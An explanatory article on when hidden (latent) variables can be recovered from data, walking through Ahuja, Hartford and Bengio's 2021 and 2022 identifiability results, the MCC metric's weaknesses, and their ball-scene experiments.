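# Jason Hartford, Kartik Ahuja and Yoshua Bengio on when hidden variables can be recovered from data

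## What it means to recover hidden variables from data

Jason Hartford, Kartik Ahuja and Yoshua Bengio are machine-learning researchers who worked together at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In their joint work on the theory of representation learning, they study when a system that sees only raw data, such as the pixels of an image, can work out the quantities that produced the data. In *Properties from Mechanisms*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) proved what a learner can recover if it knows something about how those quantities change over time. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) relied instead on actions that change only a few of the quantities at once. They presented the papers in 2022 at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS.

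### Where the question came from

Hartford came to the subject from economics and causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. In his doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Architectures and learning algorithms for data-driven decision making* (2021), he trained deep networks to predict the effects of policy changes. This is harder than ordinary prediction because a new policy changes the conditions under which people make decisions, so a model fitted to the old conditions may no longer hold. He then joined Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, as a postdoctoral researcher. Hartford's website lists him and Ahuja as joint first authors of the ICLR paper; they chose the order of their names at random.

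In an interview with Rosie Niven, *Meet the researcher*, Hartford said that as a postdoc he worked on ways to deal with unstructured data such as images and text, which he felt were "really missing in causal inference". Causal methods normally start from a table whose columns are already meaningful variables, such as dose, age and blood pressure. An image has only pixels, and researchers don't want to know whether a particular pixel causes a patient to recover. In the abstract of a talk at the McGill Statistics Seminar (2022), he wrote that experimenters can often collect images and sensor readings cheaply, but need extensive engineering and domain knowledge to extract the underlying factors before any causal analysis can begin.

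A second motive is generalisation. In the 2022 paper, Ahuja and colleagues noted that the large models of the day often failed on examples unlike their training data. They argued that a model would cope better if it learned the causal mechanisms relating the underlying variables, since those mechanisms stay the same when the data shift. In the 2021 paper, they also hoped that recovering the underlying factors would let later systems learn from fewer examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had earlier trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and could not confirm that better separated variables reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. Ahuja and colleagues did not offer AI safety as a reason for the work in either Mila paper.

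### Balls, images and encoders

Both papers use a scene of moving balls as their running example. At any moment the scene has a state, such as the position of each ball. These positions are latent variables, which means they help generate the data but the learner never observes them. The full list of latent variables is called z. A rendering program turns z into an image x, and the unknown function that maps one to the other is the observation map g, so x = g(z). The positions of two balls on a flat surface take four numbers to describe, while the images in the 2022 experiments had 64 × 64 pixels.

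An encoder is a learned function that maps an image to estimated latent variables ẑ. The ideal encoder would be the inverse of g, but g is unknown and the training data contains no examples of z.

Both papers assume that g is injective, meaning that two different states never produce the same image. Otherwise, no encoder could recover the state from the image. For example, if one ball is entirely hidden behind another, it could move slightly without changing the image. A still frame also does not show speed, so if velocity is a latent variable, each observation must contain more, such as two successive frames. Hartford discussed the limits of this assumption in his 2022 McGill talk.

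In the 2021 paper, Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the learner's decoder, the function that turns estimated latent variables back into an image, reproduces every image perfectly. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but make it to isolate the difficulty that remains once reconstruction is perfect.

That difficulty is uniqueness. A problem is identified if exactly one solution fits, given unlimited data and no limit on the size of the model. Exact recovery is usually too much to ask for, since nothing in an image fixes whether the learner should measure positions in inches or centimetres, or which ball it should list first. The useful definition is therefore looser. The latent variables are identified up to a class of transformations if every solution that fits the data has the form ẑ = a(z), where a is some member of that class. The smaller the class, the stronger the result.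 Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, set out three standard classes, which look like this for two balls at horizontal positions z₁ and z₂:

| Class | What each learned variable is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | one true variable, in unknown order and units | (−2z₂, 0.5z₁) |
| Elementwise nonlinear | an invertible function of one true variable | (z₂³, tanh z₁) |
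| Affine | a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant, with no information lost | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) |

In the last row, the learner has kept all the information needed to redraw the scene, but it has no number that stands for the first ball alone. Anyone asking what happens when that ball moves has to unmix the variables first.

### Why independent samples cannot settle the answer

Suppose the learner has an unlimited pile of images, each drawn independently of the others, with no labels and no order in time. Let z₁ and z₂ be the horizontal positions of two balls, measured from the centre of the picture, and let them be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Now rotate that point by 45 degrees:

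u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A rotation preserves distances from the origin, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². The new pair therefore has the same density as the old one, which means u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables.

This gives an alternative to the true solution. Its encoder outputs u₁ and u₂. Its decoder first undoes the rotation, using z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and then draws the image with g. When both balls are at position 1, the alternative encoder outputs (0, 1.41), and its decoder turns this back into (1, 1) and draws the same image. The alternative reproduces every image perfectly, and the new images it generates at random follow the same distribution as the real ones, so more data cannot rule it out. But up to scale, u₁ is the gap between the balls and u₂ is their midpoint, so moving one ball changes both variables.

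Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, apply this argument to variational autoencoders, networks that learn an encoder and a decoder together while assuming a simple distribution, often a normal one, for the latent variables. The same problem arises for independent variables with any continuous distributions. Applying each variable's own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse of the normal distribution function then makes it standard normal. Rotating the normal variables and reversing the two steps gives new variables that have the original distribution, but each of them mixes the old ones. The argument also covers dependent continuous variables, because a theorem that Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 provides a way to turn them into independent normal ones, which can then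 be rotated in the same way.

Locatello and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method given only the images cannot tell these sets of variables apart, so it must fail on at least some of them. In their experiments, on six methods and seven data sets, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true variables. They note that the theorem only rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure a learner can exploit, but someone then has to say what that structure is.

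### Measuring recovery

To test a method, researchers generate data from latent variables that they know and compare these with the learned ones. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It starts from the correlation between every true variable and every learned variable, ignoring signs. It then pairs the two sets off one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total, and averages over the d pairs:

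MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

A score of 1 means recovery up to permutation and scaling.

For the 45-degree rotation, z₁ and u₁ have covariance 1/√2 and each has variance 1, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three correlations have the same size, so both possible pairings give an MCC of about 0.71.

That is the lowest score that any rotation of these two variables can receive. For a rotation by an angle θ, the MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which never falls below 0.71. A rotation by 10 degrees still scores 0.98. Another common score, R², measures how well a linear regression can predict the true variables from the learned ones. It gives the 45-degree rotation a perfect 1 because the rotation loses no information. R² therefore cannot show whether a method has separated the variables.

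The MCC has a more serious weakness when the true variables are correlated. Joshi and colleagues work through a case in which each learned variable is one true variable plus a fraction ε of the other. If the true variables have variance 1 and correlation ρ, each matched pair has correlation

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5 and uncorrelated variables, this comes to 0.89. With ρ = 0.9 it rises to 0.99, though the mixing is unchanged. Very small samples also inflate the score. In one of their tests, pure noise scored 0.83 with only twice as many samples as learned variables. These problems matter widely because 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed, all from 2020 to 2025, relied on the MCC. The inflation from correlation matters particularly for Hartford's line of work, because the Mila theorems are meant to cover latent variables that depend on one another.

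### The earlier remedy and its price

Before these papers, most guarantees came from independent component analysis, or ICA. Its central assumption is that the latent variables are statistically independent, so the learner can look for an encoder whose outputs are also independent. When g is linear and invertible, this works as long as the variables are not normally distributed. Suppose the two balls have positions spread evenly between −1 and 1. The possible states fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. In the diamond, u₂ must be zero whenever u₁ takes its largest value, so the rotated variables depend on each other and the learner can reject them.

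This advantage disappears when g is nonlinear, because a nonlinear transformation can mix the variables and still map the square onto itself with the same even spread. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) responds by restricting g, on the idea that each latent variable should influence the observation in its own independent way. The more common response is to give the learner extra information, such as a time segment or a class label, and to assume that the latent variables are independent once that information is fixed.

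The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose the recording has two segments. In the first, both positions have variance 1, and the rotation cannot be detected, as before. In the second, z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is then half the difference between those variances, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the rotated variables are not independent in that segment and the learner can discard them.

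Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem for injective g. With n latent variables, each having k statistics that vary with the extra information, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 sufficiently different conditions. For example, five variables whose variances alone change would need at least six segments. Under some further assumptions, the learner then recovers each variable separately, up to an elementwise nonlinear transformation. However, if the variables are normal and only their means shift between segments, the learner cannot distinguish them from rotated versions of themselves. In a 2019 test on synthetic data with five latent variables and 40 segments, their method reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants of it failed to recover the variables.

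Ahuja and colleagues accepted these results but found the independence requirement too limiting. In their example, which again uses the balls, each ball has a different mass, shown by its colour, and all start with the same momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, so if every ball starts with a momentum of 6, a ball of mass 1 moves at speed 6, a ball of mass 2 at speed 3 and a ball of mass 3 at speed 2. Mass and velocity are then inversely correlated, although both are valid descriptions of the scene. A method that requires independent variables has to reject the right answer, and adding a time stamp to the starting frame does not make mass and velocity independent.

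Correlated variables are close to the normal case in causal inference, because variables that influence one another usually end up correlated. Assuming independence therefore tends to exclude the systems Hartford wanted to study. He and his co-authors said their primary motivation for the 2021 paper was to avoid that assumption. They instead made assumptions first about the rules by which the latent variables change from one moment to the next, and then about actions that shift only a few of them.

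## Recovering variables from known rules of change

In the 2021 paper, Ahuja and colleagues give the name mechanism to the rule that takes the latent state at one time to the state at the next, and write it m. A recording then follows two equations:

x_t = g(z_t)  
z_(t+1) = m(z_t)

For a ball that rolls freely, m adds the distance covered in one time step to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. When two balls collide, a different mechanism applies. In the simplest case, the same mechanism applies at every step, and the learner knows that mechanism exactly but doesn't know g.

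### What one known mechanism leaves open

Take a candidate encoder f, with a decoder f⁻¹ that inverts it perfectly. To test the pair, encode an image, apply m to the result, decode, and compare the output with the image that actually came next. The candidate survives if the two agree for every possible state z:

f⁻¹(m(f(g(z)))) = g(m(z))

Now define a(z) = f(g(z)), the function that turns the true latent variables into the learned ones. Applying f to both sides of the equation gives

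m(a(z)) = a(m(z))

So a must commute with m, meaning that transforming the state and then moving it forward in time gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. An invertible function with this property is called an equivariance of m.

Conversely, any equivariance a of m gives an encoder that predicts correctly. The encoder is f(x) = a(g⁻¹(x)), and its decoder is f⁻¹(z) = g(a⁻¹(z)). For an image of state z, this pair predicts g(a⁻¹(m(a(z)))). Because a commutes with m, that equals g(a⁻¹(a(m(z)))), which is g(m(z)), the correct next image. The learner therefore recovers z up to the equivariances of m, which is the paper's main theorem, and more data from the same mechanism cannot narrow the answer. The theorem requires a transition from every possible state but assumes nothing about how often each state occurs, so it allows any correlation between the latent variables.

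The theorem rules out the 45-degree rotation that independent images could not. Suppose that at each step one ball keeps 0.5 of its distance from the centre and the other keeps 0.9, so m(z₁, z₂) = (0.5z₁, 0.9z₂). From the state (1, 1) the balls move to (0.5, 0.9), which in rotated variables is (−0.28, 0.99). A learner using the rotated encoder starts from (0, 1.41), applies m and gets (0, 1.27) instead. It therefore predicts the wrong image, so the data rule out the rotation. If both balls kept the same fraction, the rotation would commute with m and the data could not rule it out.

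An ordinary autoencoder, which only reconstructs its input, corresponds to m(z) = z. Every invertible function commutes with this mechanism, so the theorem gives no constraint. Many physical mechanisms allow the variables to be partly recovered. If a law of motion has the same form in metres and in inches, the learner can't recover the unit, and if it treats several balls alike, the learner can't recover their order.

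### Adding a second mechanism

One variable is enough to show how much a second mechanism helps. Let m(z) = 2z. An equivariance must satisfy a(2z) = 2a(z), and setting z = 0 gives a(0) = 0. Using the condition n times gives

a(z) = 2ⁿ a(z/2ⁿ)

As n grows, z/2ⁿ approaches zero, where the smooth function a is almost a straight line with slope c = a′(0). In the limit a(z) = cz, and c can't be zero because a is invertible. The learner therefore recovers the variable up to its unit and sign. This result depends on a being smooth, because the function that doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged also commutes with m, but has a kink at zero.

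Now suppose that at some known time steps the variable follows z + 1 instead. Then a must also satisfy a(z + 1) = a(z) + 1. With a(z) = cz this becomes cz + c = cz + 1, so c = 1 and the learner recovers z exactly. The shift alone would not be enough, because a(z) = z + 5 and a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz) also satisfy its equation. Each mechanism alone allows infinitely many solutions, but a(z) = z is the only smooth one that satisfies both.

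In general, a learner that knows several mechanisms, and knows when each applies, recovers the latent variables up to the equivariances that all the mechanisms share. Ahuja and colleagues call this a blessing of more complex environments. An experimenter can take advantage of it by changing the balls' masses or shapes, or the strength of gravity. Gravity can also fix the unit of length. If the learner knows that a falling ball gains 9.8 metres per second every second, positions represented in inches won't fit that rule. Another mechanism helps only if it lacks an equivariance that the others share. If every mechanism treats two balls alike, the learner still can't determine their order.

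Whether a remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the variables will be used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, made this precise for models defined by an observation map and a distribution over latent states. A task has a well-defined answer if every solution that fits the data gives the same answer. Predicting the next image is well defined under any shared equivariance, but predicting the effect of moving only the first ball is not if a surviving equivariance mixes the two balls.

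### When the learner has only a list of candidates

Someone who wants to learn latent variables from video will rarely know the exact mechanism. A weaker assumption is that the learner has a set of candidate mechanisms and may choose whichever one fits. This creates a second kind of ambiguity, which Ahuja and colleagues call imitation. A candidate m₂ imitates the true mechanism m₁ if some invertible a satisfies

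a(m₁(z)) = m₂(a(z))

The learner can then pair the wrong variables with the wrong mechanism and still predict every image. For instance, exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so a learner that may choose either operation can confuse a sum of variables with a product of their exponentials. Ahuja and colleagues prove that equivariance and imitation are the only sources of ambiguity for deterministic mechanisms.

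Suppose the variable always moves by 1, but the learner allows for a shift of either 1 or 2. With a(z) = 2z, a true step from z to z + 1 becomes a step from 2z to 2z + 2. The learner can then fit all the data with a shift of 2 and still get the scale wrong.

If shifts of 1 and 2 both occur in the recording, this mistake is no longer possible, because doubling would turn them into shifts of 2 and 4, and 4 isn't on the list. Adding a mechanism to the list can therefore remove an imitation only if the system uses that mechanism. Adding an unused one leaves existing imitations in place and may create more. Some ambiguity can remain even when the system uses every mechanism on the list. If it uses shifts of 1 and −1 and the learner doesn't know when each occurs, *a*(*z*) = −*z* swaps them, and the learner can't tell the direction. Applying *a* twice restores the original variable. Ahuja and colleagues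 show that something similar holds whenever the list is finite and the system uses every mechanism on it: for each mechanism, applying *a* enough times produces one of its equivariances.

A very flexible list, such as every function that a large neural network can represent, defeats the method. For any invertible a, the candidate m₂(z) = a(m₁(a⁻¹(z))) imitates the true mechanism, and a sufficiently flexible list will contain it. The rotated balls show how this works. A learner that may use any linear rule can keep the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ and adopt the rule

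u₁ → 0.7u₁ − 0.2u₂  
u₂ → −0.2u₁ + 0.7u₂

which reproduces the true motion exactly. Good prediction by a learned encoder and a learned transition model is therefore no evidence that the encoder has separated the variables.

### Affine mechanisms

The affine family, m(z) = Mz + b, where M is a matrix and b an offset, lies between a known mechanism and an arbitrary one. Such rules approximate many physical systems over short time steps. A single affine mechanism can still leave much about the variables undetermined. For example, if m doubles z₁ and quadruples z₂, it commutes with a(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²), which mixes the variables nonlinearly.

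The remedy is to keep M fixed and vary the offset b. For d latent variables, the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues assumes that b takes at least d + 1 known values, whose differences from the first value point in d independent directions. This is a stronger requirement than the two distinct offsets they mention when introducing the result. Two balls on a flat surface have four coordinates, so they require at least five offsets.

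To see why this is enough, write down the commuting condition for two offsets b and b′:

a(Mz + b) = Ma(z) + b  
a(Mz + b′) = Ma(z) + b′

Subtracting one from the other gives a(y + δ) = a(y) + δ, where δ = b − b′ and y can be any state. With d independent differences, a can differ from the identity only by a constant plus a function that is periodic along those directions, like the sine function above. A regularity condition on a rules out the periodic part, leaving a(z) = z + p, so the learner recovers every variable, in the right order and units, up to a constant. The constant must satisfy Mp = p, so it is zero unless M leaves some nonzero vector unchanged. The theorem also places conditions on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of M. The original proof uses them, but the shorter argument here does not need them when there are d independent differences.

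If the learner knows only that the mechanism is affine and that b alone changes, it is guaranteed to recover the variables only up to an affine transformation. For any invertible matrix A, the learner can replace M with AMA⁻¹, adjust the offsets to match, and fit the data just as well. The recovered variables are free of nonlinear distortion but may still be mixtures of the true ones.

### Random mechanisms

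Real systems seldom move predictably, so the 2021 paper extends the theory to noisy mechanisms, written m(z, U), where U is a fresh random draw at each step. The learner must match the distribution of the next image given the current one. The result has the same form, except that a transformed mechanism needs to agree with a candidate only in distribution, and it also requires g, a and their inverses to be smooth.

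If each ball drifts by an independent, normally distributed amount with the same variance, the rotation again goes undetected, as it did for normally distributed positions. Other kinds of noise prevent this. According to Ahuja and colleagues, David Klindt and co-authors showed in 2020 that latent variables are recoverable when each one changes by an independent amount v with density proportional to exp(−|v|^α), up to scale, and α is below 2. Setting α = 1 gives the Laplace distribution, in which most changes are small and a few are large, and α = 2 gives the normal distribution.

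With α = 1, the probability of a movement depends on |v₁| + |v₂|. If one ball moves by 1 and the other stays still, the sum is 1. In the rotated variables, the same movement has a sum of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, so the rotated encoder assigns it the wrong probability. More generally, any transformation that fits must preserve distances measured in this way, so it must be affine, by a theorem of Stanisław Mazur and Stanisław Ulam. Because the movements are independent and not normal, the transformation can only reorder the variables, change their signs and add a constant offset, by the classical result behind independent component analysis.

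This argument works for every α other than 2, including values above 2 that Klindt's theorem did not cover. Like Klindt's, it requires the noise distribution and the distribution of starting states to be known. Ahuja and colleagues also derived a version for very short time steps in which the noise distribution can be unknown, provided the noise is independent across variables, has mean zero and isn't normal. Both versions require the changes in the variables to be independent, but not the variables themselves, so two balls may start in correlated positions as long as their random movements are unrelated.

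### Learning the mechanism as well

The 2021 preprint contains theorems and proofs but no experiments, and Ahuja and colleagues list three obstacles to using it. They did not specify a loss function for training the encoder, though the requirement to predict the next image suggests one. They also had no general way to keep an encoder invertible when it maps a large image to a few numbers, and no method for learning the mechanism and the representation together. In their 2022 paper, they added that exact recovery without knowing the mechanisms had remained an open question.

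In September 2026, Liu, Huang and Shi's *I Act Therefore I Am* gave conditions under which a learner can do both jobs at once. They studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Their learner sees the action taken at each step and fits an encoder together with a transition model. Prediction alone would reward an encoder that maps every image to the same point, so the training objective also rewards spread-out representations.

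The transition model can be nonlinear, but each latent variable must receive its own independent noise, given the previous state and the action. This restriction replaces the short list of candidates in the earlier theory. Actions must also change the transitions in enough different ways. For d variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions, or nine for the four coordinates of two balls. For each action, the first and second derivatives of every variable's log transition density form a vector of 2d numbers. Subtracting one reference action's vector from each of the others must give an invertible matrix. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the variables up to order and an elementwise nonlinear transformation.

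With normally distributed noise, this condition fails if actions change only the average movement. The second derivative is −1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so half the rows of the matrix are zero if the variance never changes. The condition also fails if actions change only the variance, because each variable's two derivatives then change in a fixed proportion. Actions therefore have to change both the average movement and the variance. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found worse recovery when actions changed only one of them.

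In those simulations, the MCC, here computed from rank correlations, rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven actions for even the smallest systems they tested, which had five variables, so recovery seems to decline gradually when there are fewer actions than required. The MCC fell much further, to 0.53, when they removed parts of the observation and g stopped being invertible. The learner was less successful at working out which variables influence which, with a best score of about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had recovered the variables themselves with a score of about 0.96.

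Tests on simulated control tasks with images confirmed that a model can retain information about the hidden variables without separating them. On one task, Liu and colleagues could decode the true state almost perfectly from an existing JEPA-style model (R² of 0.989), but the model's MCC was only 0.485. Their own method had a higher MCC in all four environments.

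## Recovering variables from actions that change only a few of them

The results on known mechanisms assume that the learner knows the rule by which the latent variables change, or at least has a short list of candidates for it. In their 2022 paper, Ahuja and colleagues instead assumed that each action changes only a few of the latent variables. For example, pressing a key in the video game Space Invaders moves one small figure and leaves the rest of the game as it was. The player doesn't need to know how far the figure moves or how the program stores its position. An action that changes few latent variables can still change many pixels. Scrolling through a document, for instance, redraws most of the screen but changes only one number in the program's state.

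### Pairs of images before and after an action

The learner sees an image x = g(z), and then a second image x̃ = g(z + δ), taken just after an action has added a shift δ to the latent variables. It never observes δ, but it knows which pairs come from the same action, and each action adds the same δ in every scene. The learner makes a guess δ′ for each action and trains an encoder f so that

f(x̃) = f(x) + δ′

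holds for every pair. In practice, it minimises the average squared difference between the two sides. An encoder that maps every image to zero would also satisfy the equation if all the guesses were zero. To exclude this, the guesses must span all d dimensions, so with two variables the learner needs two guesses that point in different directions. This method deals with two of the obstacles left over from 2021, because it comes with a loss function and nobody has to build an encoder that is invertible by design.

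With a(z) = f(g(z)) as before, the training condition becomes

a(z + δ) = a(z) + δ′

which is a case of imitation, with one shift reproducing the effect of another. As in the 2021 theory, the latent variables can depend on one another. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Francesco Locatello and co-authors had already used sparse shifts to prove that a learner can recover latent variables, in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), but they assumed that the variables were independent.

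The 2022 theorems still assume that the variables are continuous and that every combination of values can occur. Two variables may be strongly correlated, but one can't be an exact function of the other. The theorems as stated therefore don't cover the 2021 paper's example of balls with equal momentum, whose mass determines their velocity, although according to a footnote this requirement can be relaxed.

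### Why the learned variables are affine

Differentiating both sides with respect to z removes the constant δ′ and leaves

J(z + δ) = J(z)

where J is the matrix of slopes of a. The slopes must therefore be the same at both ends of every step δ. An affine function satisfies this because its slopes never change. The proof has to exclude functions whose slopes vary in between and then return to their old values.

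It does so with a regularity condition, called Assumption 3 in the paper. If a slope has the same value at both ends of a step, the mean value theorem implies that its rate of change along δ is zero somewhere in between. Every starting state gives at least one such point, and the condition requires these points to form a set with non-zero volume. The function a must also be analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is zero on a set with non-zero volume is zero everywhere, so the slopes don't change along δ at all. If there are d shifts in independent directions, the slopes are constant and

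a(z) = Az + c

for some matrix A and constant c. Substituting this into the training condition gives Aδ = δ′ for each action. Since the guesses span all d dimensions, A must be invertible. For two balls on a flat surface, four independent shifts are enough to recover the positions up to an affine transformation, and so far the argument hasn't used sparsity.

### What happens without the regularity condition

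The 2021 theorem on affine mechanisms uses the same condition. In a footnote, Ahuja and colleagues conjectured that all analytic functions satisfy it, which would make the condition unnecessary. The conjecture is false, because the function a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz), which fitted a shift of 1 in the earlier one-variable example, is analytic but violates the condition. The function is invertible because its slope, 1 + 0.2π cos(2πz), never falls below 0.37. It violates the condition because the rate of change of that slope, −0.4π² sin(2πz), is zero only when z is a multiple of ½, and these isolated points have zero total length.

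With two variables, a similar function can mix them. Suppose one action shifts the variables by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). Then

a(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + 0.1 sin(2πz₂), z₂)

fits both actions with exactly the right guesses, although the first learned variable depends on both true ones. Replacing 0.1 with 10 gives another invertible solution, in which z₂ can easily have more influence than z₁ on the first learned variable. So without the condition, even actions that change one variable at a time don't guarantee that the learner will separate the variables.

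The learner can't check the condition directly, because a depends on the unknown map g. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing shifts whose sizes have an irrational ratio. If a second action moves the same variable by √2, the slope must repeat after steps of 1 and after steps of √2. Combinations of these steps can get arbitrarily close to any distance (five steps of √2 forwards and seven steps of 1 back give a net move of about 0.07), so a continuous slope must be constant. With actions that each change one variable, this takes two actions per variable instead of one, and the learner has to adjust the sizes of its guesses as it trains.

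### Actions that change one variable

Suppose that one action shifts the variables by (2, 0) and another by (0, 3). The learner knows only that each action changes a single variable, so it makes guesses with a single non-zero entry, say (0, 1) and (1, 0). The matrix A must turn (2, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 3) into (1, 0), which gives, up to a constant,

ẑ = (z₂/3, z₁/2)

The order and the units are wrong, but each learned variable corresponds to one true variable. Had the learner guessed (1, 1) and (1, −1), it would have found

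ẑ = (z₁/2 + z₂/3, z₁/2 − z₂/3)

which fits the pairs equally well but mixes the variables.

The same reasoning proves Ahuja and colleagues' main theorem. If an action shifts variable j by b, and the learner guesses a shift of c in variable k, then column j of A has only one non-zero entry, c/b, in row k. With one such action for each of the d variables, the learner recovers all of them up to permutation and scaling. It doesn't need to know which variable an action changes or by how much.

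The actions do have to be sparse, and d actions alone can't confirm that they are. Suppose the actions move both balls, by (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the learner guesses (1, 0) and (0, 1). It fits every pair perfectly and recovers (z₁ + z₂)/2 and (z₁ − z₂)/2, the midpoint of the balls and half the gap between them. Any d independent guesses can fit any d independent shifts in this way. Further actions can test the assumption. If a third action moves only the first ball, for example, both learned variables change, which shows that something is wrong.

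### Actions that change several variables

Many actions can't be confined to a single variable. A robot arm that pushes a ball will usually change both of the ball's coordinates. Suppose there are two balls, each action pushes only one of them, and each ball is pushed in at least two different directions. If the learner knows which actions affect the same ball, it can separate one ball's coordinates from the other's, but each ball's two coordinates may remain mixed. In general, if actions change separate blocks of variables, the learner recovers each block up to an affine transformation.

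Overlapping blocks give a stronger result. Suppose the experimenter adds actions that move the horizontal coordinates of both balls together, and others that do the same for the vertical coordinates. Write the first ball's position as (z₁ₓ, z₁ᵧ) and the second ball's as (z₂ₓ, z₂ᵧ). For one of the learned variables, the first set of actions gives

ẑ₁ₓ = a₁z₁ₓ + a₂z₁ᵧ + a₃

while the second set gives

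ẑ₁ₓ = b₁z₁ₓ + b₂z₂ₓ + b₃

Both equations must hold in every state. The second doesn't contain z₁ᵧ, so a₂ must be zero, and by the same argument b₂ is zero. This leaves ẑ₁ₓ = a₁z₁ₓ + a₃, so the learner has isolated the first ball's horizontal position even though no action changed it alone.

The general theorem separates the variables that two blocks share from those that belong to only one of them. If the blocks share exactly one variable, the learner recovers it up to scale and a constant offset. One way to recover all d variables is to arrange them in a circle and use every run of p neighbours as a block. This takes p × d actions, so the four coordinates of two balls need eight actions with blocks of two, compared with four if each action changes one coordinate.

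These results assume that the learner knows which actions affect the same block. A learner that doesn't know this could try every possible assignment of actions to blocks, test each resulting encoder on actions held back from training, and reject any encoder in which too many outputs change. Ahuja and colleagues proved that this works for separate blocks, but they concede that the search is computationally intractable.

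### The 2022 experiments

The first tests used synthetic data with 6, 10 or 20 latent variables and a neural network as the observation map. When actions changed one variable each and the learner saw the effect of every action on every sample, the MCC was 0.99 in all cases. In a more practical version, each sample underwent one randomly chosen action. The MCC stayed at 0.99 with 6 and 10 variables, but with 20 it fell to 0.88 for normally distributed variables and 0.82 for uniform ones.

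The weakest result came from actions on separate blocks of two variables. With 20 uniformly distributed variables and one action per sample, the blockwise score, an average R² between matched blocks, was 0.51, compared with 0.85 when the training data included every action on every sample. With one action per sample, the theory relies on similar samples undergoing different actions. The 10,000 training samples lie far apart in 20 dimensions, which may explain the lower score.

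The image tests used a standard image network (ResNet-18) on pictures of two, three or four balls, with one action per picture. The table shows the MCC when actions changed one coordinate, when they changed adjacent pairs in the list of coordinates, and when they could change any pair. Each image experiment took about 12 hours, which was too long for Ahuja and colleagues to repeat it with several random seeds.

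| Balls (variables) | One coordinate | Adjacent pairs | Any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (4) | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.864 |
| 3 (6) | 0.981 | 0.817 | 0.912 |
| 4 (8) | 0.975 | 0.866 | 0.934 |

The results for single coordinates agree with the theorem. The theorem also predicts a score of 1 for overlapping pairs, so it does not explain their lower scores. When one of n balls moved by c, the encoder moved its estimate for that ball by only about c/2 and its estimates for the others by about −c/(2(n − 1)). It had learned half the gap between each ball and the average position of the others. For independent coordinates with equal variance, such an encoder has an MCC of √((n − 1)/n), or 0.707, 0.816 and 0.866 for two, three and four balls. These values match the scores for adjacent pairs to within 0.003.

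This encoder is worse than an affine mixture because its outputs don't change when all the balls move together by the same amount. Under simplifying assumptions, Ahuja and colleagues showed that the encoder is a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. The theorem applies to encoders that fit every pair exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

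The experiments also provide less evidence about dependent variables than the theorem might suggest. Only the normal synthetic variables depended on one another; the uniform synthetic variables and the ball coordinates were independent. For overlapping blocks, the MCC was 0.95 to 0.99 on the normal data and 0.81 to 0.88 on the uniform data. A β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with extra pressure towards independent outputs, also scored higher on the normal data (0.68 to 0.74) than on the uniform data (0.36 to 0.63). Correlation between variables can inflate the MCC, so part of the advantage on normal data may not reflect better recovery.

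### Where the assumptions are restrictive

The main theorems require an action to add the same amount in every scene, or at least within each group of similar scenes. This assumption fails if a robot arm pushes balls less far near the edge of a table. An appendix to Ahuja and colleagues' paper extends the theory to shifts that depend on the current state. If each action changes only one variable, the learner recovers each variable separately, but only up to its own nonlinear transformation. Another extension lets the size of a shift vary at random, provided the noise affects only the variables the action was meant to change.

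The theory also depends on timing, because it uses only the image taken immediately after an action, before any further effects appear. For example, if someone pushes a ball to the edge of a table, the ball may then fall, which changes other variables. Methods based on causal interventions often use later observations, when the effects have spread.

The learner must also know the number of latent variables, and the observation map must be injective. Ahuja and colleagues said future work should relax both assumptions. The injectivity assumption turned out to be a serious problem for images of several similar objects.

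### Objects that look alike

Amin Mansouri, Hartford, Yan Zhang and Bengio later pointed out, in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (2023), that a list of positions puts objects in an order that the image may not show. Suppose two identical blue balls are at 0.2 and 0.8 on a line. The states (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) produce the same image, so g isn't injective. The 2022 paper avoided this problem because its balls could always be told apart by colour.

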